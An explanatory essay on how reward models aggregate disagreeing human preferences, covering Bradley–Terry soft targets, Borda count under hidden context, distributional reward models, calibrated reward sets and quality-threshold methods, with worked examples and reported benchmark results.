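The example about the sky can include a third answer of medium length. In this version, 60 per cent of readers always rank the answers short, medium, long, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent always rank them long, medium, short. The probability that a reader prefers the shorter answer is then 0.6 for all three pairs.

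No set of Bradley–Terry scores gives 0.6 on all three pairs. If the short answer beats the medium one with probability 0.6, and the medium one beats the long one with probability 0.6, then the short answer must beat the long one with probability 0.69. If the three pairs are equally common and every soft target is exactly 0.6, the loss is lowest with scores of 0.27 for the short answer, 0 for the medium one and −0.27 for the long one. These margins are small even though every reader has a firm preference.

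The language model can turn these small margins into large differences in behaviour. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes the three answers equally often, the ideal model writes the short answer 93 per cent of the time, the medium one 6 per cent and the long one 0.4 per cent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns about this magnification in general. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a proof that a single reward can't align a model with groups whose preferences differ, and describes the same outcome, in which the model follows the majority group and ignores the minority.

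*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes that, for prompts with no single correct answer, the model should instead write each response as often as the reward model's probabilities imply. If the short and long answers were the only options, the model would write the short one 60 per cent of the time. Because it would choose without information about the reader, a randomly chosen reader would get their preferred answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.6 if the model always wrote the short one. The minority would sometimes get the answer they prefer, but fewer readers would do so overall.

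### Ranking by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's group or the instructions they received. They prove that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to another drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score.

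Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero. For a response y, this requires

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z),

where both averages are over the responses z that y might face. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

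In the first example, the short answer has the highest Borda count and is also the majority's favourite, but these can be different answers. Suppose the 40 per cent minority instead ranks the answers medium, long, short, while the majority still ranks them short, medium, long. The table shows the result when all pairs are equally common.

| Answer | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score | Answers it beats in a majority vote |
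|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0 | medium and long |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.31 | long |
| Long | 0.20 | −1.24 | none |

The medium answer gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the long one. From these scores, the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of readers prefer the medium answer to the short one, but 60 per cent prefer the short one. The model ranks that pair in the wrong order even though every soft target was exact.

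Majority labels would put the short answer first, because a majority prefers it in both of its comparisons. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, the Copeland rule. The choice between soft targets and majority labels can therefore change which answer comes first, as well as how confident the model is.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool where short and medium answers are equally common, the medium answer ranks first only when long answers make up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model that writes many near-copies of the long answer could therefore move the medium answer ahead of the short one, even if readers' preferences stay the same.

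Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible replies as candidates and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party favoured each one. The reply with the highest Borda count was each group's second or third choice, and a moderate change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons put a different reply first. The example shows that the problem can occur with real opinions, but not how common it is with chatbot responses, because the researchers chose this question to demonstrate the problem and the replies describe people's own plans.

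Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the majority in the table falsely ranked the medium answer last, that answer's Borda count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and the short answer would win.

### How much each group cares

A vote doesn't record how much the voter gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Users gain 3.2 units on average when the answer mentions it, but only 20 per cent of them vote for that answer.

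If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 20, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but every vote would stay the same. A method that uses only the votes therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons, however many it has.

Preference learning does recover that ranking in some cases, for example when the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every response. This might happen when people's judgments simply fluctuate. The condition fails when groups have firm tastes, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

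Ignoring the strength of preferences can be reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count effectively replaces each person's benefit from a response with that benefit's percentile among all the responses. Using percentiles hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme views from dictating the model's behaviour.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

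A reward model can at least indicate that people disagree about a response. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model predicts a range of rewards instead of a single score. One version uses a normal distribution, as Zhang and colleagues later did, with mean r and standard deviation s for each response, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

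where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's dialogues, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained models on both kinds of label without marking which was which. With the normal-distribution version of the method, the text explained 0.53 of the variation in reward for the combined labels, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone. The lower share for the combined labels showed that they followed conflicting standards.

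The researchers then used the predicted range of rewards to make the model more cautious. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a harmful response with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 per cent of cases. The version with fixed reward levels did so in 32.1 per cent of cases when they used the average reward and 13.4 per cent when they used the first percentile, a reward that 99 per cent of the predicted distribution exceeds. With either method, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, two points below the ordinary model's.

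Using the first percentile makes sense when the disagreement is about safety, since one strong objection may be reason enough to avoid a response. When the disagreement is about taste, it would favour answers that nobody dislikes over answers that most people love. Both versions also treat the rewards of two responses as independent draws, so they can't record that the readers who like the short answer also dislike the long one. A developer would need to know this to write a different answer for each group.

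### Sets of reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps that connection by training several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the example with opposite rankings, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough. Each function can then be used to train a separate language model.

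A small set of functions can approximate the preferences of a large population. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, one function per person, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, as for a vote share. Twenty-five functions would keep this error to 0.01 or less. The paper proves a bound of this kind, but also proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even with one prompt and exact vote shares.

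The researchers therefore build the set of reward functions one at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each new one on the remaining error, then readjust all the weights. They tested this with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries. On all four datasets, two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function could if it had to name one winner per pair.

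The single function in that comparison is easier to beat than it seems. If the majority's share on a pair is M, always predicting the majority's choice gives a squared error of (1 − M)², and always predicting 0.5 gives (M − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − M, so always predicting 0.5 does better when the average majority share is below 75 per cent. That average is 63 per cent on MultiPref and 74 per cent on HelpSteer2, so two functions that contradicted each other on every pair, and therefore averaged to 0.5, would beat the single function on both datasets. They would not beat it on PersonalLLM or the Reddit summaries, where the averages are 76 and 84 per cent, so the results on those datasets are more convincing. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft targets would have been a stronger comparison, because it can also predict values between 0 and 1.

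Even a perfectly calibrated set may not correspond to real groups. Suppose 20 per cent of readers rank the answers short, medium, long, 40 per cent rank them medium, short, long, and 40 per cent rank them long, short, medium. The shorter answer of each pair still gets 60 per cent of the votes, as in the example with opposite rankings. But in that example 60 per cent of readers ranked the short answer first and 40 per cent ranked it last, whereas here only 20 per cent rank it first and nobody ranks it last. Exact shares on every pair therefore can't show whether the short answer is divisive or a compromise.

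Asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend collecting feedback on three responses at a time, or another richer form of feedback, because pairwise votes can fail to separate hidden groups.

The developer must also decide how to use the separate language models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests showing users several answers, merging the answers into one, choosing the model that fits a user's stated preference, or picking a model at random according to the weights. It also suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of these on highly contested questions.

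### Fixing the scale with quality thresholds

Predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each response creates more unknowns than votes can determine. Fang and colleagues show that adding the same number to every mean leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 0.76, as do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

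The problem is probably worse in practice than this proof suggests. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt with each other, so the shift and the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. When a prompt has just two responses, the model must estimate two means and two standard deviations using only one vote share and what it has learned from other prompts.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add information about how good each response is on its own. They set a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, and consider the probability that a person's reward for the response exceeds each one. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals these two probabilities,

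s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84 per cent of people rate a response above 0 and 16 per cent rate it above 2, the thresholds lie one standard deviation either side of the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the figures for a second response are 69 and 31 per cent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, which means people disagree more about it.

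In the experiments, these ratings came from models, not people. The researchers scored the responses with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek-V4 judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response therefore has a single label of low, middle or high, rather than the share of people who chose each label. The standard deviation learned from such labels may reflect how hard the score is to predict from the text, not how much people disagree.

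The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the vote shares plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy on these quality labels. The table compares the results with those of three models trained without quality labels, all based on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Ranges cover the three sources of quality labels. PPE-P is a benchmark of human choices between chatbot answers. A model that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 on it (lower is better).

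| Test and training data | Bradley–Terry, soft targets | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy: MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| RewardBench accuracy: HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| RewardBench accuracy: HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| RewardBench accuracy: PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
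| PPE-P Brier score: MultiPref | 0.248 | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0.243–0.247 |
| PPE-P Brier score: HelpSteer2 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.263 | 0.241–0.252 |
| PPE-P Brier score: HelpSteer3 | 0.276 | 0.291 | 0.275 | 0.254–0.258 |
| PPE-P Brier score: PersonalLLM | 0.262 | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.245–0.249 |

The threshold models were more accurate on RewardBench than the soft-target model in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gain was large on MultiPref, where the soft-target model did worse than guessing, and small on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on HelpSteer2, its accuracy was 87.1 per cent with soft targets and 87.6 to 88.8 per cent with thresholds. When it was trained on MultiPref, its accuracy was 72.6 per cent with soft targets, 78.3 per cent with only a mean and variance, and 80.7 to 83.1 per cent with thresholds.

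These gains may have little to do with disagreement. Skywork scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, and the DeepSeek judges score 81.7 and 86.1 per cent, so their quality labels contain a good deal of information about which response is better. None of the competing models received that information. A fairer test would add the same labels to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Fang and colleagues show that the thresholds weaken the correlation between the predicted mean and standard deviation, but that doesn't establish that people disagree more about responses with a high standard deviation.

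The comparison between soft targets and majority labels is useful on its own because three of the four datasets contain human votes. With soft targets, the small model had better Brier scores on PPE-P for three datasets and about the same score for HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on RewardBench was higher for two datasets and lower for the other two. The 8-billion-parameter model was 0.4 to 3.6 points more accurate on both benchmarks with soft targets, whether it was trained on MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

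Fang and colleagues also used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, then scored its answers with a larger reward model. The soft-target model did better than the majority-label model and the plain mean-and-variance model, both of which soon led to answers that the larger model scored lower. The threshold models did best. When they used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, penalising responses with a high standard deviation improved the choice further. But the larger reward model also gives each response a single score, so these tests can't show whether any of the methods served any group of users better.

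### The case for a compromise

One reply to these objections is that an average over people may be as fair as any other rule. A deployed model has to write something, and if it can't tell which kind of reader it has, every policy will disappoint someone. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrower majority behind them, though critics object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

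Shirali and colleagues defend using the mean reward across types of user. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the users' rewards give a ranking that the preference data can determine. The data cannot determine a ranking based on the reward of the worst-off group, because adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes no votes but can change which group counts as worst off.

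However, neither Borda count nor ordinary DPO maximises the mean reward. In the example with opposite rankings, suppose each reader values their favourite answer at 1, their least favourite at 0 and the medium answer at v. The mean reward is 0.6 for the short answer and v for the medium one, so the medium answer is the better compromise if v is above 0.6. Bradley–Terry training ranks the short answer first whatever v is, because the votes contain no information about v.

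*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get in the worst case, as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit from the trained model. The more decisively people vote for what benefits them, the less their votes reveal about how strong their preferences are, and the larger the ratio can be. With no penalty for leaving the reference model, the worst case for reward-model training and DPO is at least about twice that of Nash learning from human feedback, which is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats in a direct vote. With the penalty, it can be exponentially larger or even unlimited, depending on how the developer samples pairs. But Nash learning wouldn't help the minority in either of the first two length examples. Without the penalty, the trained model would always write the short answer, which wins every direct vote.

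Defending a compromise also assumes that the annotators are a fair sample of the users and that the model can't find out what a particular user wants. The second assumption is often false for preferences about length, because a chatbot can ask the user or infer the preference from the conversation. If it identified the user's group correctly 80 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of users would get their favourite answer, instead of 60 per cent. The assumption is more reasonable for questions of fact or safety, where Shirali and colleagues think a shared standard may matter more than individual preferences.

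Recording who cast each vote would help with the rest. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct DPO towards the mean reward if each vote comes with another vote by the same person. An exact correction requires much more data. Even with a vote from every type of user on every pair, the loss they derive uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can be exact if it also uses the other pairs. The remaining option is to train a separate reward model for each type, which requires the developer to know the types in advance.
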